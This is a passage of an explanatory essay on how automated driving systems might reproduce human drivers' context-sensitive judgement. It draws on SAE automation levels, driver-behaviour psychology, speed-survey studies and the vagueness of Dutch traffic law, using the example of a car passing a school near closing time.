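# Common-sense and context-sensitive reasoning in automated driving systems

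## Driving automation and the judgement it has to replace

Driving automation uses hardware and software to do part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Some systems steer, accelerate and brake while a person watches the road and remains responsible. Others do all the driving without supervision within stated conditions, and some of those carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. All of these systems take on work that people do with a good deal of unwritten judgement, and it is far from obvious how to replace that judgement.

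On an ordinary street with a limit of 30 km/h, traffic is flowing at about 40. It is 3:20 on a weekday afternoon. No children are in sight yet, but the school halfway along the street lets its pupils out in ten minutes.

An experienced driver takes in most of this without trying. Late in the evening she might drive at 40 like everyone else. Now she sees parents' cars waiting with two wheels on the kerb, glances at the clock, and slows before any children appear, perhaps to below 30 where parked vans hide the pavement. She also checks her mirror, because the driver behind may not have realised that children are about to come out. In August, when the school is shut, she would do none of this.

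The difference of 10 km/h has a large effect on stopping distance. Suppose a child steps out, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard on dry asphalt, at 7 m/s². From 30 km/h, the car travels about 8 metres before braking begins and 5 more before it stops, 13 in all. From 40 km/h, it needs 20 metres to stop, and it is still moving at roughly 35 km/h at the point where the slower car would have stopped.

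A machine needs each of these facts in a usable form. The posted limit (the legal maximum, here 30) can come from a map or from a camera that reads signs. Sensors can measure the speed of the cars around it, and from many such measurements engineers can work out the local speed norm, the speed that drivers on a given road usually keep and expect, whatever the limit. The school's closing time is harder to obtain because no sensor detects it. Either somebody stores a timetable, including the holidays and the early Wednesdays, or the system learns from earlier drives that this stretch fills with children at half past three. Even then, the system needs a way to conclude from "school ends soon" that it should slow down, and a way to weigh that against the law and the queue of cars behind. Much of this weighing depends on matters of degree, such as how busy the pavement is, how poor the view is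 and how soon school ends. Graded judgement means judging such conditions as more or less true, instead of simply true or false.

### Who is driving, and where

Most of the field takes its vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a global association of engineers. The taxonomy's six levels sort driving features by how they divide the work between the system and the person.

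| Level | SAE's name | What the system does while engaged | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, steps in at once when needed |
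| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does the whole driving task within its conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does the whole task within its conditions and can reach a safe stop unaided | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the same wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Rides as a passenger |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Below it the human is the driver, even with hands and feet idle. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE document, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." SAE reserves the term "driver assistance" for Level 1, but the wider usage is more convenient and covers any system that steers, accelerates and brakes under a responsible driver's supervision. Tesla's product for private owners is driver assistance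 in this sense. SAE calls a system at Level 3 or above an automated driving system, and Waymo's robotaxi service belongs in this category. On the street by the school, a person using driver assistance has to remember the bell, whereas nobody on board a robotaxi has that duty.

Level 3 is awkward because the person may stop watching while the system drives, but must still respond to a takeover request (SAE's "request to intervene"). SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and whether people can take over properly in that time is an empirical question.

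SAE International describes the levels as "technical rather than legal", so they define who has which role in the design, while courts decide liability. The levels also do not measure quality. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A person who falls asleep at Level 3 still has the duty to take over, and a Level 4 prototype with a test driver on board is still Level 4.

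A level also means little without the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions the system was designed for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because their domain is so simple. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 have to monitor the limits of their domain and prevent operation beyond them.

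An operational design domain is partly a checklist of true-or-false conditions, but applying it also takes graded judgement. SAE describes a Level 3 motorway feature that requires visible lane lines and meets a stretch where they have faded. The system can continue briefly by using its map or following the car ahead, but if the gap goes on too long, it asks the human to take over. Somebody has to decide how long is too long. Driving inside the domain requires more judgement still. A dry weekday afternoon on a mapped city street would probably satisfy all of an urban robotaxi's conditions, so the vehicle may drive there, but those conditions don't determine how fast it should pass the school.

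### From sensing to a decision

Engineers usually describe the system's work as a sequence of steps. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and other sensors to identify what is around the vehicle, where it is and how it is moving. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed based on those estimates, and the last step turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. SAE International divides the task slightly differently, into detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, signalling to others, and controlling the vehicle's motion. It excludes choosing the destination and when to travel.

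On the example street, perception may correctly report parked cars, an empty pavement and traffic at 40. If prediction uses only the objects in view, it does not account for a child who might be out of sight. Planning then receives a clear road and no reason to slow. Any resulting error would come from leaving that possibility out of the chain.

Engineers can build this judgement into a driving system in two main ways. A rule-based system follows conditions and priorities that engineers wrote, such as a lower speed cap near a school around closing time. A person can read and correct such a rule, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. A learned system uses a model that engineers trained on recorded or simulated driving. It may slow near the school because the recorded drivers did, even though none of its code is about schools. It may also learn bad habits from those drivers, such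 as speeding. A vehicle can combine both methods.

The other possibility is to leave the judgement with a person. Under traded control, the human and the vehicle take turns driving, as they do at Level 3. Under shared control, both act on the same driving task at once. For example, the driver and an assistance system may both apply force to the steering wheel. SAE defines neither term and discourages loose use of the word "control" because it has one meaning in engineering and several in law. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives advice or confirmation to a driverless vehicle, which continues to drive itself.

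### What "common sense" means here

Writers on automated driving use the phrase for at least three abilities, and few of them use it for all three at once.

One is background knowledge about the world. In an essay quoted in Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell imagines a driver who comes round a bend and finds something in the road. The driver goes straight over a torn paper bag, swerves around broken glass, and stops for a dog, but drives on towards a flock of pigeons because they will fly off. *Planning Automated Driving with Accident Experience Referencing and Common-sense Inferencing* (2023) sorts such knowledge into facts about objects (their properties and physics), relationships between objects, and interactions (actions and processes). It also proposes storing these facts in a compact database that engineers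 can edit without retraining anything. This is an attractive idea for the school timetable, but less convincing for paper bags and pigeons, because it is hard to see how the list of such facts would end.

Common sense also means sensitivity to context. In *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, the philosophers Gibea and Uszkai (2026) apply phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, to drivers who make context-dependent decisions from experience. They distinguish the good driver, who is skilled, means well and follows the rules, from the wise driver, who also copes with situations the rules don't cover. A driver used to Bucharest has learned to react fast at a green light and to merge briskly. In Thessaloniki, where far more people ride mopeds and scooters, the wise driver sees on a first visit that the same briskness would endanger those riders, and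 drives more cautiously.

The third ability is recognising exceptions, and logicians have the most exact account of it. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), which proposes basing automated driving on commonsense reasoning, models that reasoning chiefly with default rules, exceptions to them, and preferences that determine which default to follow when several apply. In the textbook example, we know only that Tweety is a bird, so we conclude that it flies. When we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one. The driver by the school reasons in the same way. Her default is to keep pace with the traffic, the approaching bell overrides it, and learning that today is a holiday would restore it. Her default is a defeasible rule, meaning one that holds unless an exception or a stronger rule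 applies.

This kind of judgement is different from good perception, although the boundary between them is not sharp. In one of SAE International's illustrations of remote assistance, a Level 4 vehicle detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. A better classifier might have labelled the object "empty bag", but the system would still have to connect that label to the fact that a car can safely drive through one. The school street shows the difference more clearly, because the children are still indoors and better perception would not help at all.

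It is also not the ethics of unavoidable crashes, which long dominated public discussion. The best-known study, the Moral Machine experiment, collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people on whom a vehicle should spare in such a crash, according to Gibea and Uszkai. They agree with the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argued in 2018 for studying mundane situations instead, such as a crosswalk with limited visibility or a left turn across oncoming traffic. Crash dilemmas specify the outcome of each choice, whereas a real vehicle can only estimate probabilities. It should not swerve into other cars just because a child alone on the pavement might run into the road. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* goes further and argues that crash dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy at all.

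Driving raises moral questions even when dilemmas about unavoidable crashes are set aside. Those dilemmas hardly ever arise, but every school day drivers must judge how much risk to a child is acceptable to save the people behind them a few seconds.

Researchers also disagree about whether a machine can have common sense or only act as if it does. Gibea and Uszkai accept that a vehicle cannot deliberate or act for reasons as a person does. They ask only for "functional" practical wisdom, which is behaviour that suits the setting, learned through training. That may be enough for a pedestrian. The approach is weakest in situations the training did not cover, where a person can fall back on understanding but the machine has only the patterns in its data.

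### Testing for it

Human drivers never have to prove that they have this judgement. An examiner watches a candidate briefly on a few streets, and the licence then covers conditions the test may not have included, such as snow, funerals, escaped horses and school closing time. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, base their proposal on this gap between what is tested and what is licensed. They argue that people are presumed, "rightly or wrongly", to have the common sense to behave ethically in new situations beyond the test, but that automated vehicles are not and probably should not be.

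It seems sound to test human drivers and automated vehicles differently. An examiner can assume that a candidate who parks neatly and yields correctly also has at least sixteen years or so of experience with people, dogs, schools and paper bags. When a vehicle performs the same manoeuvres, the test shows little beyond its ability to perform them. The 'rightly or wrongly' qualification allows that the presumption may flatter people, and a critic could answer that the fair remedy is to test everyone harder. But a software flaw can be present in every vehicle of a fleet, while a person's lack of sense is confined to one driver.

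De Freitas and colleagues would therefore add common sense to the test of road rules. Like the crash dilemmas, their test would put a vehicle in a revealing situation to see what it does, but with practical premises instead of far-fetched ones. They want its behaviour to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable, a list that *Driverless Dilemmas*, a trade-press summary from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, gives under the paper's acronym SPRUCE. "Uniform" means that the vehicle treats situations that seem alike in the same way. "Comfortable" covers psychological as well as physical smoothness, and "explainable" means that people can follow the vehicle's conduct as a story of cause and effect. They suggest a ranking of preferences, for example safety, then road rules, then the flow of traffic, together with a sense of when to depart from a rule and by how much. They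 do not expect each case to have one right answer. They expect progress to be gradual, with software updates continuing to change how the vehicles behave.

The scheme ranks safety and the law above flow, so the vehicle on the school street should not do 40, but the ranking does not determine whether it should do 30 or 20. Uniformity helps only once somebody has decided whether the street at twenty past three and the same street at midnight count as alike, which is the judgement the test is supposed to detect. The proposal is useful as a high-level list of what to look for, but an examiner would still need scenarios and pass marks.

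Tests of how well automated vehicles drive have been slow to arrive. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that design specifications alone cannot establish that an automated vehicle is safe, because its safety now includes behaviour that used to be the human driver's responsibility. According to *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, the standards in force in 2021 regulated components and design features but did not cover the ability to drive. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024), Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's testing centre for automated vehicles, was still calling on the US government to create a national driver's test for them. He wanted it to check basic competence in the traffic situations where a manufacturer plans to operate.

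Researchers are now developing such a test. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a standard "curriculum" for test tracks, with one-for-one comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers. Guo, one of the researchers, warns that early data may overstate how well automated vehicles perform, since companies choose safe environments for their first deployments. He wants the vehicles tested in situations that ordinary drivers face. On the 30 km/h street, that would mean a school day shortly before the bell, with other traffic doing 40 km/h.

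## How human drivers judge speed and share the road

A driver who slows to 28 km/h just before the school bell would probably say that the speed felt right for the street. She doesn't calculate a stopping distance. Psychologists have disagreed since at least the 1960s about what that feeling tracks. If it tracks danger, it is worth copying in automated driving systems, but otherwise it may not be.

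### Difficulty, risk and comfort

In 1964 the psychologist D. H. Taylor argued that drivers try to keep their anxiety at a constant level. Gerald Wilde later tied that level to the driver's own estimate of the chance of a collision. Under his theory of risk homeostasis, drivers keep this estimate at a target level, much as a thermostat controls temperature. If the road is widened or their brakes are improved, they speed up until the estimate returns to the target.

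The traffic psychologist Fuller explained driving behaviour in terms of task difficulty instead of risk. His task-capability interface model compares the demands of driving with the driver's capability at that moment. According to *Temporal fluctuations in driving demand*, demand depends on the traffic, the behaviour of other road users, the vehicle, and its speed and position on the road. Experience and skill set the driver's baseline capability, and fatigue, alcohol or time pressure can reduce it. *From Concept to Representation*, a 2025 restatement of the model, says the task feels easy when capability far exceeds demand and harder as the gap narrows. If demand exceeds capability, the driver can no longer fully control the car and may crash.

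Speed matters so much in this model because it is the part of demand that a driver can change at once, and slowing down gives her more time for everything else. Fuller argues that drivers choose their speed mainly to keep difficulty within a range they accept. They can also manage difficulty in other ways. *Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models* cites studies in which drivers with a second task slowed down, or paused a conversation, when the road became demanding.

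Fuller's evidence against Wilde is that drivers prefer to go slower than the speed at which their own estimates of crash probability rise above zero. He reports that feelings of risk are unrelated to those estimates up to that speed, but follow ratings of difficulty almost perfectly. So a driver who says a road feels risky more or less means that it is getting hard to drive.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy the feeling, because a street can be easy to drive and still dangerous. Driving past the school at 3:20 takes little effort, even at 40 km/h. Fuller's model can explain why the experienced driver slows down if it includes the demand she expects as well as the demand she faces. But then she slows because she knows the timetable, and the feeling follows from that knowledge.

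Other theorists doubt that drivers continuously monitor risk or difficulty. *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention* describes Näätänen and Summala's zero-risk theory, in which driving is mostly routine. Under this theory, drivers keep habitual safety margins, such as a distance to the car ahead or to the edge of the lane, and stay in a comfort zone where they feel no risk. They change what they are doing when the situation no longer matches their expectations.

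If drivers monitor difficulty constantly, their ratings of it should climb steadily as speed rises, whereas if they work by a threshold, the ratings should stay flat and then start to climb. Lewis-Evans (2012), in *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour*, designed simulator experiments to distinguish between these accounts, varying speed in some and following distance in another. The field appeared to need such tests. In an analysis he cites of more than 1,400 traffic psychology papers from 1998 to 2008, only 15% used any recognisable theory.

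### The driver's risk field

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned the threshold idea into something a computer can run. They lay a grid over the road scene and give every object a cost according to how dangerous it would be to hit. Over the same grid they lay the driver's risk field, which represents the driver's belief about where the car might be in the next few seconds, allowing for errors of perception and steering. Perceived risk is a single number:

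C = sum over all grid points of (cost at the point × risk field at the point)

The field is highest near the car and falls away along the path that the car will take if speed and steering stay the same. Its height at a distance s along that path is

a(s) = p(s − vt)²

where v is the speed, t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, and p is a constant fitted to the driver. The field ends at the distance vt. Its width grows with distance, and grows further when the driver turns the wheel, because people steer less precisely at larger steering angles.

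Suppose the driver looks three seconds ahead. The field then reaches 25 metres at 30 km/h and 33 metres at 40 km/h. At a parked van 20 metres away, the height of the field is 25p at the lower speed and about 178p at the higher one, so the van contributes about seven times as much to perceived risk at the higher speed.

The simulated driver has a desired speed and a risk threshold. While C is below the threshold, it moves toward the desired speed and can be anywhere in the lane. Above the threshold, it steers away, slows down, or does both. Psychologists call this satisficing, or settling for what is good enough instead of looking for the best. People satisfice, unlike a controller that always seeks the centre of the lane.

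Kolekar and colleagues set the model's parameters using data from one 25-year-old man, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times fast. They then compared the model's behaviour with published studies of seven situations, including curves, lane widths, parked cars and oncoming traffic. Although the model rests on one principle, it mostly reproduced the trends in those studies. It slowed in narrow lanes and moved away from a car that jutted into the road. When parked cars lined one side of the road, it shifted sideways. When they lined both sides, it had no room to shift, so it slowed more. But they compared only trends, such as whether speed rises with lane width, so the model's actual speeds could still be wrong.

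After overtaking, the risk field model does not return properly to its own lane, because an empty oncoming lane contains nothing to hit. At an intersection it would speed up, because there is more open road. Kolekar and colleagues propose adding artificial "tactical" costs to intersections, traffic lights and crossings. A school would also need one, which would have to vary with the time of day. The risk field accounts well for how drivers respond to things they can see, but the rest of their judgement has to be added by hand.

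### Cues from the street

Drivers also learn to recognize different types of road. In 1995 Jan Theeuwes and Hans Godthelp proposed "self-explaining roads", whose appearance lets people know at once how to behave and what to expect. Theeuwes (2021), in *Self-explaining roads*, attributes this recognition to statistical learning. Over thousands of journeys, people sort roads into categories without trying to, and they come to expect certain speeds, crossing traffic and pedestrians in each category. A residential street built like a main road therefore leads people to drive as they would on a main road. *Quantifying the Effects of Visual Road Information on Drivers' Speed Choices* adds that drivers who fail to perceive a risk tend to disregard speed limits and other measures meant to slow them down.

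People judge their speed partly from how fast the surroundings stream past. *Investigating the influence of visuospatial stimuli on driver's speed perception* describes an experiment in which Manser and Hancock made drivers feel they were accelerating by putting stripes of decreasing width on a tunnel wall. Bars painted across a road closer and closer together have a similar effect. In one study by Gates and colleagues, they reduced mean speed by up to 4 mph (about 6.5 km/h).

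### The 85th-percentile speed

The usual measure of how fast people drive on a road is the 85th-percentile speed, the speed that 85% of vehicles do not exceed. To compute it, an engineer records the speeds of passing cars, sorts them from slowest to fastest, and reads off the value 85% of the way up the list. A real survey needs many more cars than this, but suppose that twenty pass the school one evening at these speeds in km/h:

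26, 29, 31, 33, 34, 35, 36, 37, 38, 38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 41, 42, **43**, 45, 48, 55

The 85th-percentile speed of the twenty cars is 43, the speed of the seventeenth car when they are ranked from slowest to fastest. The mean is a little under 39. Only two cars kept to the posted limit of 30.

Engineers have long used this figure to set limits as well as to check them. They commonly post a limit at or somewhat below the 85th percentile, which would suggest 40 on this street. They reason that most drivers are sensible, so a speed that the large majority keep to is probably reasonable, and that police cannot enforce a limit that nearly everyone breaks.

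Critics object that this lets drivers set the limit they are supposed to obey, while children and parents on the pavement have no say, although they would suffer most in a collision. Repeated surveys could also keep pushing the limit up. If the city raised it to 40 and drivers still went slightly over, the next survey might justify 45. Some official guidance, including California's 2020 speed-limit manual and a national American tool from 2021, now considers pedestrians, roadside activity and the number of driveways and side streets joining the road, as well as traffic speed.

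Both sides of this argument make assumptions about how much posted speed limits affect how fast people drive, and researchers can now measure that effect across a whole city.

### What drivers do on slow streets

Orsi, Venverloo and colleagues (2025) analysed 51 million speed readings that devices fitted to cars recorded in Milan over four months of 2023. They matched each of 1,694 stretches of street with a 30 km/h limit to the five most similar stretches of the same road class with a 50 km/h limit. To measure similarity, they used software to label each pixel in street-level photographs as road, building, pavement and so on, then counted how many labels agreed.

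Cars averaged 27.19 km/h on the 30 km/h streets and 29.48 km/h on the matched 50 km/h streets, a difference of only 2.29 km/h. The 85th-percentile speeds were 38.73 and 41.97 km/h, a difference of 3.24 km/h. (The paper gives 3.45, which does not match its own figures.) The average on the 30 km/h streets was below the limit, but it includes cars in queues and cars slowing for junctions. The 85th percentile gives a better idea of how people drive when the road is clear, and on the 30 km/h streets it was nearly 9 km/h over the limit.

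Two districts, Porta Volta and Isola, lowered their speed limits from 50 to 30 km/h during 2023, so Orsi and colleagues could compare the same streets before and after. Average speed went from 23.33 to 22.70 km/h in Porta Volta and from 25.48 to 25.70 km/h in Isola. Neither change was statistically significant. These results are weaker evidence against an effect than they seem, because only about one car in eight was exceeding 30 km/h before the change, so few drivers needed to slow down. The second measurement also began only a week after the new signs went up and lasted three weeks.

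The comparison across the city has a different weakness. As Orsi and colleagues acknowledge, photographs do not capture every reason a council chooses a street for a lower limit, such as a nearby school or hospital. If Milan tended to pick streets that were already slow, the true effect of the sign would be smaller still. Other places have had more success. Islam and colleagues found a significant fall in mean speed after residential neighbourhoods went from 50 to 40 km/h, although many drivers still broke the new limit. A sign alone seems to have a small effect that varies from place to place. In the 85th-percentile debate, this means that if drivers largely ignore signs, raising a limit to fit the traffic may not increase speeds much, but a low limit won't protect anybody by itself.

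Street layout made more difference. Orsi and colleagues split Milan's 30 km/h streets into a faster and a slower half. In the slower half, facing buildings were on average almost 13 metres closer together, intersections were 49 metres closer together, and there were fewer lanes. Drivers went faster where they could see more road and more sky. These are correlations, but they fit both the risk field and the idea of self-explaining roads. They then trained a model on these features and applied it to 1,959 km of smaller streets now posted at 50 km/h. The model predicted that if the limit fell to 30 km/h, the 85th-percentile speed would be below 30 km/h on 17% of that length and above 40 km/h on 42% of it.

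The researchers repeated the analysis of street features in Amsterdam and Dubai. In Amsterdam, drivers mostly kept to 30 km/h except at night, and the exceptions were largely on main roads. The Dubai data covered three districts with too few low-limit roads, so the researchers looked at roads with a 60 km/h limit. In both cities, traffic was slower on narrower, shorter streets with fewer lanes, which supports the finding about layout. The 2.29 km/h figure was not tested in either city because the researchers made the matched comparison of speed limits only in Milan.

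In American suburbs, by contrast, a few streets account for much of the worst speeding. In *Analyzing Residential Speeding Using Connected Vehicle Data*, Feng, Park and Mondschein (2026) used two weeks of records from April 2022 in and around Charlottesville, Virginia, with a reading from each car every three seconds. Of the 3,754 residential segments, 38% had at least one reading more than 10 mph (16 km/h) over the limit, and 20% had at least one that was 20 mph or more over. A single fast reading was enough to count a segment in these figures, but on 2.7% of segments, more than a fifth of all readings were more than 10 mph over.

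These results warrant caution because the map listed no speed limit for 97% of the segments, so Feng and colleagues assumed the state's usual residential limit of 25 mph. Many of the most extreme segments also join faster roads, where drivers may still be slowing down. Their abstract describes speeding as 27 times more prevalent at night, but that figure is the ratio of segments where the rate of speeding was higher at night (1,243) to segments where it was higher by day (46). It does not mean that a driver is 27 times as likely to speed after dark. The night-time tendency was milder in Milan, where speeds on 30 km/h streets peaked between two and three in the morning.

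### Following another car

For much of a journey, drivers match the speed of the car in front and choose only the gap. Engineers measure the gap as a time headway, the number of seconds between the two cars passing the same point. Adaptive cruise control, a common form of driver assistance, keeps the headway roughly constant while the driver steers and supervises. At a headway of 1.5 seconds, the gap is about 12 metres at 30 km/h and 25 metres at 60 km/h, plus the small distance kept when the cars are stopped.

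People do not follow this rule. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, combined a Chinese experiment with 25 cars in single file, a test-track experiment in which 11 drivers made 109 runs behind the same lead car, and recordings from Californian freeways. They found the 5th and 95th percentiles of the gap at each speed. The 5th percentile rose nearly linearly with speed. The 95th rose slowly at first, then bent upwards at a speed that ranged from about 14 to 34 km/h across 11 sets of runs, which seem to correspond to the 11 drivers. In data from 22 production cars with adaptive cruise control, both percentiles rose linearly.

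Zhou and colleagues explain the bend by the shape of the headway distribution. Most human headways cluster around a typical value, as in a bell curve, but there is a long tail of extra-cautious gaps. They model a headway as the sum of a bell-curve part and an exponential part with mean τ. The headway that only 5% exceed is then approximately

μ + σ²/(2τ) + 3τ

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the bell curve. The tail changes with speed. In their fitted model τ is smallest at about 24 km/h and grows above that, so at higher speeds the most cautious gaps lengthen faster than a constant headway would require. This need not conflict with older studies, cited by Kolekar and colleagues, in which the preferred headway hardly changed with speed above 36 km/h. Those studies looked at the typical driver, and the bend is in the tail.

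The extra room may benefit everyone behind. If the leader brakes slightly, a follower with a generous gap can let it close a little instead of braking as hard, so the disturbance shrinks as it passes down the line. A controller that keeps a fixed headway reacts every time the leader brakes. In the first human convoy that Zhou and colleagues present, small disturbances died out. When they simulated the same convoy with cruise control, six waves of stop-and-go traffic formed, and across four scenarios fuel use was 2.7 to 5 times as high.

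The direction of that result is credible, since field tests have also found that commercial systems amplify disturbances, but its size is harder to believe. The automated convoy was a simulation in which every car had identical settings, calibrated on a single system. Even in the "stable" scenario, its root-mean-square acceleration was 6.2 m/s², close to the deceleration of an emergency stop, and no driver would leave such a system on for long. Ring-road experiments have shown that human drivers also create stop-and-go waves, even without an obstacle. Finally, the result concerns a simple type of driver assistance, and Zhou and colleagues say that more adaptive systems may behave differently.

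### Informal rules

At intersections and merges, two drivers have to reach compatible judgements within a second or two, and they rely only partly on the written rules. *Driver behaviour in intersections* (Björklund and Åberg, 2005) distinguishes formal rules of priority from the informal rules that drivers develop alongside them. An informal rule is a shared expectation about road use that is not in the law and may contradict it.

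Suppose a narrow lane joins a wide, straight street from the right, at a junction with no signs, in a country where traffic from the right has priority. By law, the car in the lane goes first. But the wide street looks like a main road, so drivers on it tend to keep going, and drivers in the lane who know the junction wait for them. Traffic flows smoothly even though this informal rule reverses the legal one. A newcomer, whether a person or a machine, could cause a crash by insisting on legal priority.

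Drivers also depart from the formal rule when they yield out of courtesy. A driver with priority slows outside a school to let a parent's car pull out from the kerb. She loses a few seconds and saves the other driver a long wait. This can also go wrong, because she can only signal that she herself will hold back, and a cyclist passing on her left may keep going.

Drivers often say that they settle such moments by eye contact, which is plausible at walking pace. At 40 km/h, with daylight reflecting off the windscreen, it is doubtful that either person can see the other's eyes in time, so the driver probably communicates mostly through the car's movement. Slowing early and visibly means "go ahead", and holding a steady speed means the opposite. If drivers do communicate this way, an automated vehicle with nobody at the wheel loses less than it first appears, provided that it brakes in a way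 people can understand.

*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* simulates two drivers who approach a merge, communicate, and each form a probabilistic belief about what the other plans to do. Each then acts to keep risk below a personal threshold. They avoid collisions without any rule about who goes first, and changing a driver's threshold makes that driver look more aggressive or more conservative. Modelling the pair together is important because a model that treats the other car as an object on a predicted path leaves out that its driver is also watching and adjusting. However, the simulated merge was simplified, and real merges involve more than two cars.

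Gibea and Uszkai's contrast between Bucharest and Thessaloniki showed that informal rules are local, which limits how far anyone can copy them. Attitudes to speed limits differ too. Dinh and Kubota found that drivers' willingness to exceed a 30 km/h limit on Japanese residential streets depended on whether they thought the limit appropriate, what they thought the street was for, and what rights they thought pedestrians had there. These judgments are opinions about a place as much as perceptions of it, so a vehicle that learned to drive in one city would drive in the next according to opinions held in the first.

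### When the judgement deserves imitation

Practice improves judgement when drivers notice the consequences of their mistakes. When they follow another car too closely, for example, they soon have to brake hard. They get similar feedback when squeezing past parked vans. Drivers get this kind of correction often, and there is fairly good evidence that they adapt sensibly in these situations.

Drivers learn little about rare dangers from experience. Feng and colleagues tried to link speeding to crashes but had too few crashes to work with, since only 172 of roughly 4,700 residential road segments had a reported crash in 2022. A driver who passes a school at 40 every school day for ten years makes nearly two thousand trips, and probably no child ever runs out. Each trip seems to confirm that 40 was fine. Lewis-Evans remarks that most people drive all their lives, sometimes speeding or tired,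 without a serious accident. That is to their credit, but it also means they seldom find out where their safety margin was too thin.

Drivers' errors probably tend toward too little caution. If felt risk follows difficulty, as Fuller holds, drivers will be too relaxed wherever a road is easy and the danger is out of sight, as on wide or empty streets. The sense of speed depends on the surroundings, so an open road may also make 50 feel like 40. Drivers go faster at night, when they can see less, but speed records alone cannot show whether this is poor judgement or a sensible response to there being fewer people about.

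Whose driving a developer records also matters. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (Beale and Ali, 2025) tabulates 34 million miles of everyday American driving from 2010 to 2013, partly so that developers can make vehicles drive in ways people find predictable. On roads with a 65 mph limit, drivers aged 16 to 19 drove about three quarters of their miles at up to 15 mph over the limit. When following another car, they kept a headway of under one second for 25% of the distance, compared with 11% for drivers aged 65 to 69. All of this is normal driving in the statistical sense, but a driver needs about a second just to react, and at 65 mph a car covers 29 metres in that time.

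A developer can choose to copy only some parts of human driving. Drivers' adjustments to their speed, particularly those towards caution, look more trustworthy than their usual speed. If recordings show that people who normally drive at 40 km/h past a school slow to 30 in the minutes before the bell, a system could learn to reduce its speed by a quarter. Applied to a posted limit of 30, that gives about 22 km/h. There is a separate dispute over whether the system should start from the posted limit when the rest of the traffic is doing 40.

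## What traffic law leaves to the driver's judgement

The only exact number the law gives for the school street is the posted limit of 30 km/h. Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, argues that such a limit forbids driving faster but does not permit every speed up to it. Other rules govern speeds below 30, mostly in words rather than numbers.

Prakken, a specialist in computer models of legal reasoning, bases his analysis on Dutch traffic law, which he considers similar in its main features to that of other Western countries. Dutch traffic law consists of a statute, the Road Traffic Act 1994, and a lower-ranking regulation with the detailed rules. Most of those rules are concrete, because people who meet at a junction have no time to reason from first principles. The body of law is also small and fairly stable, but it still leaves a good deal to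 the driver's judgement.

### Vagueness, open texture, exceptions and conflict

A term is vague when it has borderline cases along some scale. Several Dutch rules about vehicle lights depend on whether visibility is seriously inhibited. Thick fog qualifies and a light haze does not, but no exact visibility distance separates them. An instruction to "slow down" is vague in the same way. Such terms call for graded judgement. A legislature could remove the vagueness by writing "below 50 metres" instead, but that figure would sometimes not suit the conditions.

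A legal term has open texture when its application to new cases is not settled in advance. Dutch drivers, for example, must keep right "as much as possible". If this meant as far right as physically possible, they would brush the kerb, so Prakken interprets it as keeping as far right as is reasonable in the traffic. What is reasonable may depend on a cyclist, a deep puddle beside a bus queue, or something the drafters never imagined. "When it is safe to do so" is open in the same way. Many phrases, including "reasonable speed", are both vague and open, and Prakken largely discusses vagueness and open texture together, but they pose different problems for an engineer. She can deal with a vague term by choosing a threshold, but that is not enough for an open term because she doesn't yet know everything she ought to measure.

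Some exceptions to traffic rules are written into the law, which makes them easier to handle. At Dutch junctions, drivers give way to traffic from the right, except that drivers on unpaved roads give way to those on paved roads and everyone gives way to trams. Other exceptions come from general legal principles. If a driver carefully passes a red light to get an injured person to hospital, Dutch law can excuse her because she broke the rule to protect a legitimate interest. Traffic rules are therefore defeasible, meaning that exceptions can override them, and nobody can list all the exceptions in advance.

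Traffic rules conflict when they require incompatible actions. For example, drivers must not block a junction, and they must follow a police officer's instructions, but they cannot do both if an officer orders them to stop in the middle of a junction. Dutch law resolves this by ranking officers' instructions above signs and rules. It also ranks temporary signs above permanent ones and applies the lower of two conflicting speed limits. But the legislation did not rank every pair of rules. One article requires drivers who are pulling out, reversing or changing lanes to give way to all other traffic, which can contradict the ordinary priority rules. The Dutch Supreme Court had to settle this conflict in 2002, and ruled that the article prevails.

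### How slow is slow enough

The broadest Dutch rule is Article 5 of the statute, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. According to Prakken, it covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides a specific rule when following that rule would be dangerous or obstructive. A vehicle could therefore comply with every specific rule and still break the law.

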